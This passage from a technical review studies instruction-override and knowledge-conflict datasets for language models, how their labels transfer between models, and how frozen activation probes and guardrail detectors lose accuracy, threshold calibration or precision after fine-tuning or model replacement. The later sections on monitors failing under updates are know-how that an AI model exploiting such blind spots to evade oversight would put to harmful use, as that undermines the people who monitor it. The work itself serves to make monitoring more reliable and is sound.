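where the means are over all prompts. If every r is either 0 or 1, the result is 1. If every prompt has the same rate p, the result is p / (2 − p), the chance value from before. Real sets of prompts fall somewhere in between, and this self-agreement is the ceiling against which to judge the overlap between two models.

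Neither paper measured this ceiling with repeated runs on the same altered prompt, because both took a single greedy answer. Repeated greedy runs would also hide instability, because a model would agree almost perfectly with itself even on prompts where it would fail in half of its sampled runs. Rewording the prompt reveals some of this instability. In *HACK*, one model's failures under two kinds of prompt had an overlap of only 0.29 to 0.47, and its failures under different groups of realistic prompts had an overlap of 0.3 to 0.5.

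By the conversion above, the same model repeats about 45% to 64% of its failures when the kind of prompt changes, while a different model repeats 17% to 28% of them under the same kind of prompt. At the middle of each range, the overlap between models is roughly a quarter of the way from chance to self-agreement. This estimate is crude because changing the kind of prompt is a bigger disturbance than a second run, so self-agreement on an unchanged prompt is probably higher. Even so, much of the disagreement between models would occur without any change of model.

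In the same work, models were highly certain of their wrong answer in between 9% and 43% of failures on known questions, for instance because they gave the first token a high probability. These confident failures recurred more often across prompts. For Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, their overlap between groups of realistic prompts was 0.41, compared with 0.14 for random sets of failures of the same size. For Gemma-2-9B, the figures were 0.28 and 0.06. A label based on a confident failure is therefore more likely to hold when the prompt is reworded. The team did not test whether it is also more likely to hold when the model changes.

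### Failures that larger models share

All of these figures come from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested much more capable models. Their questions are also closer to overrides, because a familiar association competes with a condition in the prompt. One of their two tests has 500 questions about everyday choices. In one question, a tester is waiting at a pad to check a trailer's brakes, and the user asks whether to tow the trailer there or walk there without it. A model that recommends walking has ignored that the tester needs the trailer.

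DeepSeek-chat got 182 of the 500 questions wrong, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 81 wrong, GPT-5.2 44 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 18. Hu and colleagues don't report how often each pair of models failed together, but their totals suggest considerable overlap. At least one model failed on 211 questions. If the models had failed independently at these rates, the number would have been about 266. The actual number is closer to 182, which is what it would have been if DeepSeek-chat had failed on every question the others got wrong.

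The same totals set limits on how many failures the models shared. DeepSeek-chat avoided failure on only 29 (211 − 182) of the questions that at least one of the other three models got wrong. Claude failed on 81 questions, so the other three models together failed on at least that many, and DeepSeek-chat must have failed on at least 64% of those. If failures were independent, the expected share would be 36%. This is much stronger evidence of correlated errors than the results from the small models.

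But the overlap in failures is uneven. The other three models made 143 errors between them, and at most 114 of those can be on questions that DeepSeek-chat also got wrong. So at least 68 of DeepSeek-chat's 182 failures were on questions that none of the other three got wrong. Gemini failed on 18 questions, so at least 90% of DeepSeek-chat's failure labels would be false for Gemini. When one model fails far less often than another, most of the second model's failure labels are wrong for the first, even if the second model also failed on nearly all the questions the first got wrong.

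Part of the correlation probably reflects differences in difficulty between types of question. At least one model failed on 59% of the scenarios about testing whether a device works, but on only 12% of those about scanning an attached label. If some types are hard for every model, their failures will be correlated even if nothing else links the models. GPT wrote the scenarios and Claude checked them, which may also have affected those two models' error rates.

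In the other test, a model chooses which of two similar scientists fits a description. For example, a paragraph might fit both Edward Witten and Albert Einstein until its last sentence, which says that the person never won the Nobel Prize in Physics. The researchers ran 2,925 such questions on the same four model families, each with more and with less reasoning. They also asked the models about the relevant facts in separate yes/no questions. With little reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got both facts right for 76% of the questions, but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those cases. As with the smaller models, failures were often not due to missing knowledge.

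All eight configurations failed on ten of the questions. If failures were independent, this would almost never happen for even one question, since Gemini failed on only about 3% of the questions in either mode. Most of the ten were about where someone studied or which award they had won, and Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that different models learned the same misleading associations. However, each model family appears twice among the eight configurations, so some of the agreement is within a single family.

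The paired configurations also suggest that changing the reasoning setting within one model can make as many stored labels false as changing the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 699 errors with little reasoning and 182 with more, so at least 517 of the 699 failure labels, or 74%, became false. Switching DeepSeek V3.2 from its ordinary mode to its reasoning mode cut errors from 1,089 to 309 and made at least 72% of the failure labels false. These percentages are minimums because some of the remaining errors may have been on questions the model had answered correctly under the first setting.

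### Why a shared association does not give a shared label

The small models shared few failures, while the large ones apparently shared many. The difference is more likely to come from the questions than from the models. Simhi and colleagues started with questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six, then recorded its mistakes. Hu and colleagues built their questions around associations that many models are likely to have learned. Override datasets are more like Hu's questions than Simhi's, so we have reason to expect more overlap than the small models showed.

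Even so, models that learn the same association don't necessarily learn it equally well. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, gave three models extra training on invented facts about 50 pairs of fictional people. Both people in a pair shared some of the facts, and the researchers varied how often the training text linked a shared fact to one of them. They then measured how far mentioning that fact moved the model's preference towards that person:

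| Model | No extra exposure | Half | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.028 | 0.131 | 0.232 |
| Llama-3.2 | 0.002 | 0.014 | 0.064 |
| Ministral-3 | 0.013 | 0.095 | 0.564 |

More exposure strengthened the preference in all three models, but the effect was about ten times as large in Ministral-3 as in Llama-3.2. The researchers retrained only the last four blocks of layers in each model, so full training might produce smaller or larger differences. If the pattern holds with full training, two developers could train models on the same text and still get preferences of very different strength.

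A strong association also doesn't determine whether a model will fail. On the questions about scientists, Tong and colleagues asked for a description of each candidate and counted how often a keyword that fitted both appeared. The keyword's frequency differed between the candidates by 34 percentage points on questions the model had got wrong and by 32 points on questions it had got right, so the associations were about equally strong in both groups.

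## Can a conflict dataset built for one model be reused on another?

A researcher can usually reuse the prompts and the rules for checking responses, but has to run each new model on the stored prompts and label that model's responses to find out which prompts are conflict items and which of those the model overrides.

Most of the practical experience comes from the related problem of knowledge conflicts, where a supplied text contradicts a fact the model has stored. There too, nobody can say that a model stuck to its own answer without first finding out what that answer is.

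### Finding one model's conflicts

An early and clear version of the procedure comes from Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*. They took six collections of questions, each question paired with a document that contains the correct answer, and ran three steps separately for every model:

1. They asked the question without the document. Asked which disease Nikola Tesla caught in 1873, a model might say malaria.
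2. They removed every question where the document did not contradict the model. Most of these were questions the model had already answered correctly. The rest were answers that differed from the official one but that the document still supported, for example because they were too broad.
3. They asked the remaining questions again with the document, which gives cholera as the disease, and told the model to answer from it. They then counted how often the model gave the correct answer, repeated its original answer or gave a different wrong one.

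Repeating the original answer is the closest thing here to an override. It was rare, at between 0.1% and 6.2% of conflicts depending on the model and collection. The number of conflicts left after step 2 varied much more:

| Collection | Questions | Llama2-7B | Mistral-7B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 12,836 | 6,916 (54%) | 6,538 (51%) | 4,996 (39%) |
| TriviaQA | 7,785 | 2,555 (33%) | 2,119 (27%) | 1,185 (15%) |

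Mixtral answers more questions correctly from memory than Llama2-7B does, so fewer documents contradict it. If a researcher reuses the Llama2-7B conflicts on Mixtral, at least 1,920 of the 6,916 Natural Questions items (28%) and 1,370 of the 2,555 TriviaQA items (54%) will not be conflicts, even if every Mixtral conflict is also a Llama2-7B conflict. On most of those items, Mixtral will give the right answer with or without the document, and the researcher will record that it followed the document.

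These are old models, and the problem grows as models improve. GPT-3.5 Turbo had only 766 conflicts on TriviaQA, and Kortukov and colleagues expect stronger models to need more obscure questions. The number of conflicts also depends on the type of question. On NewsQA, whose questions are about particular news articles, the three models in the table had conflicts on 82%, 80% and 78% of items, because none of them could answer much without the article.

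Even when a question creates a conflict for two models, it may be harder for one than the other. For example, one question asks who was the main performer at a Super Bowl halftime show, and the document names Coldplay as the headliner and mentions Beyoncé as a guest. The document therefore contains the original answer of a model that said Beyoncé, but not of one that said Madonna. On Natural Questions, Llama2-7B was 8.8 percentage points more likely to repeat its original answer when the document contained it, and Mixtral was 10 points more likely. A dataset that records only whether there is a conflict omits the model's original answer, which affects the result.

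A stronger model can have more conflicts than a weaker one. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built the widely used ConflictQA dataset by asking each model for an answer with supporting background, then having ChatGPT write a persuasive passage for a different answer. One passage claims that the capital of the Kingdom of France is Néma, a town in Mauritania. They kept a model's answer, right or wrong, if the background supported it and the model gave the same answer again after seeing that background. From about 14,000 questions in the PopQA collection, they kept 9,544 for GPT-4, 8,027 for Llama2-7B and 3,787 for Vicuna-33B. GPT-4 has the most conflicts here because questions it answers correctly also count.

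ConflictQA also shows a limit to reusing prompts. ChatGPT wrote each passage to contradict one model's answer, so a passage that contradicts GPT-4's answer may agree with Vicuna's. The passage can still be used with Vicuna, but only after someone checks what Vicuna answers without it.

### Filtering separately for each model

Researchers now use three designs when they want to test several models. One is to do what Kortukov and colleagues did and build a set for each model. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, applied it to questions with at least two defensible answers. They asked each model whether each answer was correct, in several wordings, and kept a question only if the model consistently accepted one answer and rejected the other. They started with about 13,700 questions and ended with these sets:

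| Model | Questions kept |
|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 177 |
| OLMo2-13B | 456 |
| Mistral-7B | 2,893 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4,250 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6,217 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7,250 |

OLMo2-7B probably holds a view on more of these questions than the 177 it kept. Models tend to say yes when a user asks whether something is correct, and saying yes to both answers removes the question from that model's set. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this tendency and treat their sets as a conservative minimum. The size of a set therefore depends on how a model responds to yes/no questions as well as what it knows, which may be why the smaller Qwen2.5 model kept more questions than the larger one.

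Filtering separately for each model is the right design for describing one model or collecting examples to train its detector, because every item is a conflict for that model. But it makes comparisons between models unreliable, because each model answers a different set of questions. In one task, Sun and colleagues told the models to ignore a passage and answer from their own knowledge. GPT-5.2 scored 89% when the passage agreed with it and 34% when a plausible passage contradicted it. OLMo2-7B's score fell from 56% to 12%. Each drop is informative because a model's two scores come from the same questions. The gap between 34% and 12%, however, could come from the models, the questions or both, since one score is based on 7,250 questions and the other on 177.

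### Keeping only what every model knows

The obvious remedy is to give all the models the same items and keep only those that create a conflict for every model. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) did this in *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough* with five recent models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-27B. They sampled 150 multiple-choice questions on health, psychology and economics. A language model rated 142 of them as having a wrong option plausible enough to support a convincing false document. They then kept only the 86 questions that each of the five models answered correctly at least 80% of the time without the document.

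Asking the models the same questions allows a comparison that separate question sets could not support, because differences in the results come from the models. In a multiple-choice test that also drew on older conflict datasets, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept to their own answers most often, while Gemini behaved more like the two open models.

Keeping only questions that every model can answer narrows the sample to widely known facts. It also favours questions on which the models have strong priors, because a model that alternates between two answers is likely to fail the 80% rule. Override rates on such a set may be quite different from the rates on prompts that users send. The set also contains only correct beliefs, whereas Kortukov and colleagues kept only questions that a model got wrong, so for any one model the two methods select almost entirely different questions from the same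 pool.

Adding a model can only shrink the set, and part of the shrinkage is noise. In the multiple-choice test, each model answered every question five times and normally needed at least four correct answers to pass. A model that answers a question correctly on 90% of runs would pass about 92% of the time, but five such models would all pass only about 65% of the time. The rule would therefore reject about a third of these questions even though all five models know the answer quite well. A model that is right on only 60% of runs would still pass about a third of the time. More runs per question would reduce both errors.

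Luo and colleagues reuse the same pool of 142 screened questions for each group of models, since the screening depends only on the questions. They reapply the accuracy rule for each group because different models may answer different questions correctly.

### Trusting the benchmark's answer key

The design that takes the least compute skips the run without the conflict. The researcher assumes that every model would give the benchmark's official answer without the conflict, and scores all models on all items. Li and colleagues scored much of their knowledge-conflict experiment this way. They put a false statement, such as "Amazon has its headquarters in Tokyo", before a question and measured how often a model still gave the factually correct answer.

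With no false statement, the reported accuracy of Gemma-2b, a small open model, was 94% on capital cities, 64% on company headquarters and 47% on company founders. With a one-sentence false statement, accuracy on founders fell to 2.7%. Gemma couldn't name the founder on more than half of the questions even without the false statement, so someone who assumes it had memorized every founder would wrongly conclude that the statement overrode its memory on 97% of the questions.

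The same assumption can make a good result look bad. Li and colleagues' method for strengthening a model's memory raised accuracy on founders to 43% even against a full paragraph of false evidence, close to the 47% that Gemma scores when nothing contradicts it. The scoring does little harm for their purpose, which was to compare methods on the same model. When they analysed which parts of the model were responsible, they used only capital cities that the model had named correctly without the false statement.

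This design makes overrides hard to label in MemoTrap, a dataset that Li and colleagues also used. In one prompt, the model must write a quotation that starts with "Better late than" and ends with the word "early". Gemma-2b gave the requested ending for 26.5% of the proverbs. The other 73.5% could include both familiar endings, which are overrides if Gemma can follow the instruction, and endings that are neither familiar nor requested. A compliance score alone doesn't separate these two cases or show whether Gemma had learned each proverb.

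An answer key can also go out of date. Luo and colleagues note that the "memory answers" in ConflictQA are GPT-4's answers from when the dataset was built, and that newer models may not choose them. They filter out items where the models' answers differ from the key.

Researchers can reuse a published benchmark without relying on its labels. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) takes 400 prompts each from ConflictQA and NQ-Swap, a similar dataset with altered passages, and first gets each model's answer to the question without the passage. It then tests whether the model assigns a higher probability to the passage's answer than to its own. Qwen3-8B did so on 98% of the ConflictQA items and 88% of the NQ-Swap items. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) also reuses conflict passages from an existing benchmark and tests the model's knowledge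 by giving it the question alone. Both checks add one short run per item, or a few if the researcher wants a more stable answer.

### An example with 1,000 items

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 word problems and tells three models to return twice the correct answer. When asked for just the correct answer, model A solves 850 of them, B solves 800 and C solves 600. A and B solve 740 of the same problems, and all three solve 520 of the same problems. For simplicity, assume all three models can double a number and that each by default gives the undoubled answer to any problem it can solve.

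Suppose also that the models behave identically. Each overrides the instruction on 20% of the 520 problems that all three can solve and on 10% of the other problems that it can solve. That makes 137 overrides for A (104 + 33), 132 for B and 112 for C. All of these numbers are invented, but they show how much the design alone can change the result:

| Design | Items for A, B, C | Override rate, A | B | C |
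|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filtering | 850, 800, 600 | 16.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% |
| Common set | 520, 520, 520 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Answer key, counting only undoubled correct answers as overrides | 1,000 each | 13.7% | 13.2% | 11.2% |
| Answer key, counting everything except the doubled correct answer as an override | 1,000 each | 28.7% | 33.2% | 51.2% |

Separate filtering makes C look slightly worse than A because a larger share of C's items are problems that every model can solve, and overrides are more common on those problems. The common set correctly shows no difference between A and C, but its 20% override rate is higher than any model's rate on all the problems that model can solve.

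C can't solve 400 of the problems, so its ranking under the answer key depends on how those failures are scored. C looks like the most obedient model if they count as compliance, and by far the least obedient if they count as overrides.

Suppose the researcher built the dataset for A alone and a colleague wants to use it for C. C solves only 600 problems in all, so at least 250 of A's 850 conflict items (29%) are not conflict items for C. The remaining items still need new override labels, because two models that can answer the same questions correctly can still fail on quite different ones, as the small models that Simhi and colleagues tested did.

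A sensible procedure is to run every model on the plain version of all 1,000 problems and store the results. The researcher can then train each model's detector on that model's own set and compare models on the common set. Reporting the rates separately for the common problems and the others would also show that A, B and C behave alike.

A researcher who adds a fourth model has to run only that model. If it solves 468 of the 520 common problems, the common set shrinks to those 468, and the researcher recalculates the rates for A, B and C from their stored responses. Without those responses, the researcher would have to run all three again, which may be impossible if a provider has withdrawn one of them.

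### What a reusable dataset should store

The dataset needs four kinds of record, and they differ in what a new model requires:

| Record | What to do for a new model |
|---|---|
| The prompt, with its full instruction | Reuse it |
| A neutral version of the prompt | Reuse it and run the new model on it |
| The checker | Reuse it and test it on a sample of the new model's responses |
| Raw responses, with model version and settings | Keep the old ones and add the new model's |

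The neutral version makes the same request without the instruction that goes against the model's habit. If the conflict prompt asks for code without comments, the neutral version gives the same programming task and doesn't mention comments. Both prompts should ask for the answer in the same format, because a belief measured in one format may not show up in another. Sun and colleagues measured beliefs with yes/no questions but ran their main test as multiple choice. OLMo2-7B chose the answer matching its recorded belief only 56% of the time, even when the passage agreed with that belief and the instruction was to answer from the model's own knowledge.

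The checker is the program or written rule that decides whether a response is the requested one, the habitual one or neither. It should take the habitual response from the new model's neutral run, because a fixed answer key may describe another model's habit. It must also recognise the same answer in different words. Kortukov and colleagues compared a trained classifier with exact matching, which treats "three" and "3" as different answers. On hand-labelled responses from one collection, the classifier was right 92% of the time and exact matching 22%. When they used exact matching and skipped the filtering in step 2, the share of apparently retained answers was 2% to 9% across the six collections. With the classifier and the filtering, it was at most 3.4% for either of the two 7-billion-parameter models.

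A language model can serve as the checker, but its priors can skew its marking. In one example from Sun and colleagues, the question was whether a toothache can be treated at home, and the passage recommended sandpaper and motor oil. The official answer was yes. The response also said yes and repeated the passage's advice, but GPT-4o marked it incorrect because the advice was dangerous. On 50 responses, GPT-4o's chance-corrected agreement with human markers was 0.79, compared with 0.90 between the humans. Conflict datasets often request false or odd responses by design, so this error is likely to affect the responses that comply.

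Storing raw responses lets researchers correct labelling errors later. Kortukov and colleagues read 100 of Mixtral's responses that their pipeline had counted as a different wrong answer. Of these, 42 had the wrong format, 10 were correct answers that the checker had not recognised, and 13 were correct answers where the benchmark's own answer was wrong. If they had stored only the labels, nobody could have found these errors later without running the model again. Stored responses also let later researchers change the rule that turns several runs into one label. This requires a separate entry for each run, containing the response, model version, chat template, system prompt, sampling settings and reasoning mode.

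## What can go wrong with a detector when the model under it changes?

Re-eliciting shows which prompts the new model overrides, but not whether the old detector still finds them. When a model changes, it may override different prompts, its activations may move relative to the probe, the scores may all shift past the alarm threshold, or overrides may become rarer or more common. Each change can happen without the others and needs a different remedy.

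Take an invented example. A team has 1,000 stored prompts that are conflict items for both an old model and its successor. The old model overrides the instruction on 200 of them and the new one on 120, and 80 prompts are in both groups:

| | New model overrides | New model follows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model overrode | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Old model followed | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

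The override rate falls by only 8 percentage points, but 160 labels change, because 120 prompts leave the override group and 40 join it. The results for this example are calculated from these counts and some stated assumptions, not measured in an experiment.

### Four separate changes

Labels can change while the probe's scores stay the same. If developers retrain only a model's later layers, as Tong and colleagues did, a probe on an earlier layer gives every prompt the same score as before. Raising the sampling temperature can also change a model's behaviour without affecting its activations on the prompt. To find label changes, a team has to collect and label new responses to the same prompts, then count how many prompts changed label in each direction. Comparing override rates is not enough, because a rate of 20% would not change if 40 prompts left the override group and 40 others joined.

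The relation between the model's activations and the probe's score, called the readout, can change while the model's behaviour stays the same. For example, a probe might double the first activation and subtract the second, so a prompt with activations of 3 and 1 scores 5. Swapping those two positions throughout the model, along with every weight that writes to them or reads from them, leaves the model's output the same for every prompt, but the probe now receives 1 and 3 and gives a score of −1.

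Even a small shift in the numbers that a detector takes as input can make it much less accurate. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated a drift of about one degree in a safety classifier's inputs, and its AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.50, which is no better than chance. To check whether the mapping from activations to labels has changed, a team can compare a frozen probe with a refitted one on the same correct labels. Duan (2026) made this comparison in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates* and found that refitting recovered a median of 98% of the AUC that the frozen probes had lost.

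A threshold problem arises when all the scores rise or fall together. This moves prompts across the alarm threshold but leaves the AUC unchanged, as in the example with seven prompts. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) reports one update in which the false-positive rate rose from 1% to 15% while the AUC fell by less than 0.01. The problem shows up only in the true-positive and false-positive rates at the threshold in use.

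Shire and Kim could measure the false-positive rate on stored harmless prompts because whether a prompt is harmless doesn't depend on the model. For an override detector, the equivalent of a harmless prompt is one on which the model follows the instruction, and a new model may not follow it. In the example, the new model overrides the instruction on 40 of the 800 prompts where the old model followed it. If the detector correctly flags one of those 40, a team using the old labels will count it as a false alarm.

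The base rate of overrides can change even if the label for each prompt stays the same, because users may start sending different prompts. For instance, a company might put the new model into a product whose users seldom ask for unusual formatting. Statisticians call this label shift, a confusing name here because the labels themselves stay the same and only the proportion of positives changes. To measure it, a team needs labelled responses from the new model to a random sample of current prompts. A test set balanced to contain half overrides can't reveal the change.

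A detector that reads only the prompt text avoids two of these problems. It gives each prompt the same score whichever model is in use, so neither the readout nor the threshold can drift. But its AUC on the stored labels also stays the same, however much the model's behaviour changes.

### Comparing frozen and refitted probes on old and new labels

To separate changes in labels from changes in the readout, a team can run the new model on the stored prompts, record its activations and calculate four AUCs:

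| | Old labels | Re-elicited labels |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe | How well the old probe ranks prompts by what the old model did | How well the old probe predicts what the new model does |
| Refitted probe | How well a new probe can recover the old model's behaviour from the new model's activations | How well a probe built for the new model predicts its behaviour |

Each refitted probe trains on the same kind of labels as those used to test it, but on different prompts.

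A team that leaves its detector in place needs to know how the frozen probe scores on re-elicited labels. The refitted probe's score on the same labels shows roughly the best this type of probe could do. If that score is much higher, refitting is worthwhile, but the readout may not have moved. The old probe may still be reading the activations correctly and predicting the old model's behaviour, which the new model no longer shares. A high score for the frozen probe on the old labels would support that explanation.

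The following AUCs are invented, apart from the values of 0.66 and 0.74, which come from the formula in the next part:

| What changed | Frozen probe, old labels | Frozen probe, new labels | Refitted probe, old labels | Refitted probe, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Readout only | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Labels, and the frozen probe predicts the new behaviour | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
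| Labels, and the frozen probe predicts the old behaviour | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Labels, and the activations reveal only the old behaviour | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.74 |

A frozen probe can predict the new behaviour if it has learned to recognise an internal sign that the model is about to override an instruction. When the new model shows that sign on different prompts, the probe's scores change too. A team that tested it only on old labels would see an AUC of 0.66 and might discard a detector that works well. The team might react the same way to the 0.60 in the second row, where the probe does need refitting. In the last two rows, the detector scores a reassuring 0.95 on the old labels but only 0.74 on the new ones. Refitting helps in one of those cases. In the other, the team would have to look for the signal at another layer or use a different kind of detector.

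Duan's comparison of frozen and refitted probes used mostly prompt labels, so the columns for old and new labels would be identical. This isolates the readout well, but it doesn't test whether a probe can predict behaviour that has changed. For instance, Duan calls one set of probes "refusal-compliance", but their labels record whether the prompt is safe or unsafe. Those probes held up well after fine-tuning, but that doesn't show they could predict what the fine-tuned models would refuse. Shire and Kim cite an anonymous submission that makes a similar point about compressed models, where a probe for harmful prompts can keep its AUC with no guarantee that the model still refuses those prompts.

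Detecting a change in the threshold or the base rate requires the alarm rates and a count of overrides, because none of the four AUCs shows either change.

### How old labels make a good detector look bad

Suppose a detector predicts the new model's overrides with an AUC of A. Let a be the share of prompts the old model overrode that the new model also overrides, and b the share of prompts the old model followed that the new model overrides. In the example, a is 80/200, or 0.40, and b is 40/800, or 0.05.

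The derivation assumes that, among prompts with the same new label, the detector's scores do not depend on the old label. The 80 prompts that both models override must therefore have the same distribution of scores as the 40 that only the new model overrides. Likewise, the 120 that only the old model overrides must have the same distribution as the 760 that neither overrides.

To calculate the AUC on the old labels, we pair each of the 200 old overrides with each of the 800 other prompts and ask how often the old override scores higher. The new labels divide these 160,000 pairs into four groups:

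| New model's behaviour on the old override | New model's behaviour on the other prompt | Share of pairs | Chance that the old override scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | Follows | a(1 − b) = 0.38 | A |
| Follows | Overrides | (1 − a)b = 0.03 | 1 − A |
| Overrides | Overrides | ab = 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Follows | Follows | (1 − a)(1 − b) = 0.57 | 0.5 |

Multiplying each share by its chance, adding the results and simplifying gives

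AUC on old labels = 0.5 + (a − b)(A − 0.5)

If A is 0.95, this is 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.45, or about 0.66. Most of the loss comes from the 59% of pairs in which the new model does the same thing on both prompts. Its behavior doesn't separate the two prompts, so the detector scores the old override higher only half the time. Even a perfect detector of the new model's overrides would score only 0.675 under this assumption.

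The formula comes from general research on learning from incorrect labels. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) derived it in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* for a set of correct labels and a corrupted version of them. Here the new labels are the correct set and the old labels are the corrupted version. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019) derived an equivalent result by a different method in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*.

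Old labels also distort the detector's measured operating point. Suppose the detector catches 80% of the new model's overrides and flags 5% of the prompts where that model follows the instruction. Under the same assumption, it flags 70 of the 200 old overrides (64 that the new model still overrides and 6 that it doesn't). It also flags 70 of the other 800 prompts. Its true-positive rate measured against the old labels is therefore 35%, and its false-positive rate is almost 9%.

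If the assumption holds for several detectors, they still rank in the right order on the old labels, because a higher A always gives a higher result. But the differences between them shrink. Two detectors with true AUCs of 0.95 and 0.85 would score 0.66 and 0.62 on the old labels, and sampling error could easily hide that gap in a smaller dataset.

A team could rearrange the formula to recover A from the AUC on the old labels only if they knew a and b. Estimating those requires re-eliciting labels for at least a sample of prompts, and with that sample they could measure the new AUC directly, without the assumption.

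### A detector that still predicts the old model

The opposite mistake is to trust a detector because it scores well on old labels. Suppose a detector still predicts the old model's overrides with an AUC of 0.95. To find its AUC on the new model, we swap the old and new labels in the formula. We now assume that among prompts with the same old label, the detector's scores do not depend on the new label.

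The old model overrode the instruction on 80 (67%) of the 120 prompts where the new model overrides it, and on 120 (14%) of the 880 prompts where the new model follows it. The difference between these rates is 0.53, so the AUC on the new labels is 0.5 + 0.53 × 0.45, or about 0.74.

The same 160 labels changed in both cases, and the results (0.66 and 0.74) differ only because the two models override different numbers of prompts.

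### When the scores depend on both labels

The independence assumption is often unlikely to hold. In the log-odds illustration, an equal shift on every prompt mainly reversed borderline labels. After such a shift, the 120 prompts that leave the override group may still be closer to an override than most of the 760 that neither model overrides. A detector that responds to the strength of the conflict would then give those 120 prompts higher scores, so its AUC on the old labels would be above 0.66.

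To see how much this could matter, suppose the scores in all four groups follow bell curves of the same width, and an old override adds a fixed amount to a prompt's score. Suppose also that, among prompts with the same new label, old overrides score higher than the others 75% of the time. If the AUC on the new labels stays at 0.95, the AUC on the old labels is about 0.82.

The dependence can also lower the AUC on the old labels. If developers trained the successor specifically on the old model's failures, its activations on those prompts might look unusually compliant. Suppose that, among prompts with the same new label, old overrides score higher than old non-overrides only 25% of the time. The same calculation then gives an AUC of about 0.50 on the old labels, so the detector would appear useless even though its true AUC was 0.95.

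A detector that predicts the old model's overrides may also have an AUC above 0.74 on the new model. The new model may still override the prompts that the old model overrode most reliably, and the detector probably scores those highest. If prompts that the new model overrides score higher than other prompts with the same old label 75% of the time, the AUC on the new model is about 0.86. So neither 0.66 nor 0.74 is a limit, and measuring how far the true AUC is from them requires re-elicited labels.

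The assumption also matters when a team refits a probe on the new model's activations with the old labels. Menon and colleagues show that if the assumption holds for the activations themselves, the best ranking for the old labels is also the best for the new ones, given a flexible enough probe and enough data. However, a probe can fall further short of that ranking as a − b shrinks. Charoenphakdee and colleagues add that some common training methods can settle on a different ranking when labels are wrong. One is logistic regression, which both Duan and Shire and Kim used for their probes.

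If the activations still distinguish the 120 prompts that only the old model overrides from the 760 that neither model overrides, a probe trained on the old labels will learn to detect the old model's behaviour. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) examines label errors that depend on the individual example, but its results for ranking require further conditions. One is that each example's chance of being mislabelled if it is positive and its chance if it is negative add up to less than one. A prompt whose label has certainly reversed violates that condition.

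### Why precision falls when overrides become rarer

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. It depends on how common overrides are as well as on the detector:

precision = (true-positive rate × base rate) / (true-positive rate × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Suppose a detector catches 80% of overrides and falsely flags 5% of other prompts on both models. On the old model, it catches 160 of the 200 overrides and falsely flags 40 of the other 800 prompts, so its precision is 160/(160 + 40), or 0.80. On the new model, it catches 96 of 120 overrides and falsely flags 44 of the other 880 prompts. Its precision falls to 96/(96 + 44), or 0.69, although its AUC and operating point are the same.

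The detector may still be at least as useful overall despite this fall in precision. It misses 24 overrides on the new model, down from 40, and its total errors fall from 80 to 68. But 31% of its alarms are now false, up from 20%. If false alarms cause serious problems, the team may want a higher threshold even though the old one still gives the same alarm rates.

The effect is much larger if overrides are rare in ordinary use. At a base rate of 1%, the same detector has a precision of 0.14. On a balanced test set its precision would be 0.94, which would give a team little idea how many false alarms to expect.

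If the team in the example checked the 140 alarms on the new model against the old labels, only 70 would count as correct, again assuming that scores don't depend on the old label. The apparent precision would be 0.50, down 30 percentage points from 0.80. About 11 of those points come from the lower base rate, and the other 19 from using the wrong labels.

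## Do probes still rank prompts correctly on a fine-tuned or successor model?

Of the four changes, researchers have tested a shift in the readout most directly, by applying an old probe unchanged to a new model. Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree. Duan found that fine-tuning often makes frozen probes much less accurate. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found that frozen probes work about as well on heavily retrained successors as on the original models.

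The two studies can both be right, because their probes mostly detect different things and read different parts of the prompt. On the one dataset the studies share, their results are close.

### What each study found

Duan trained linear probes on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and applied them unchanged to updated versions of those models. Some versions were quantised, meaning their numbers were stored in fewer bits to save memory. Others were fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged, or with QLoRA, which does the same on a quantised model. The probes detected harmful requests, personal data, high-stakes situations, or unsafe requests among similar-sounding safe ones.

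The benchmark has 2,520 cells, one for each combination of model, probe type, update, layer and training sample. Duan counts a fall in AUC of at least 0.05 as a big drop.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Big drops | AUC below 0.70 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, three kinds | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1% to 3% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA, merged into the model's weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43% | 14% |
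| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

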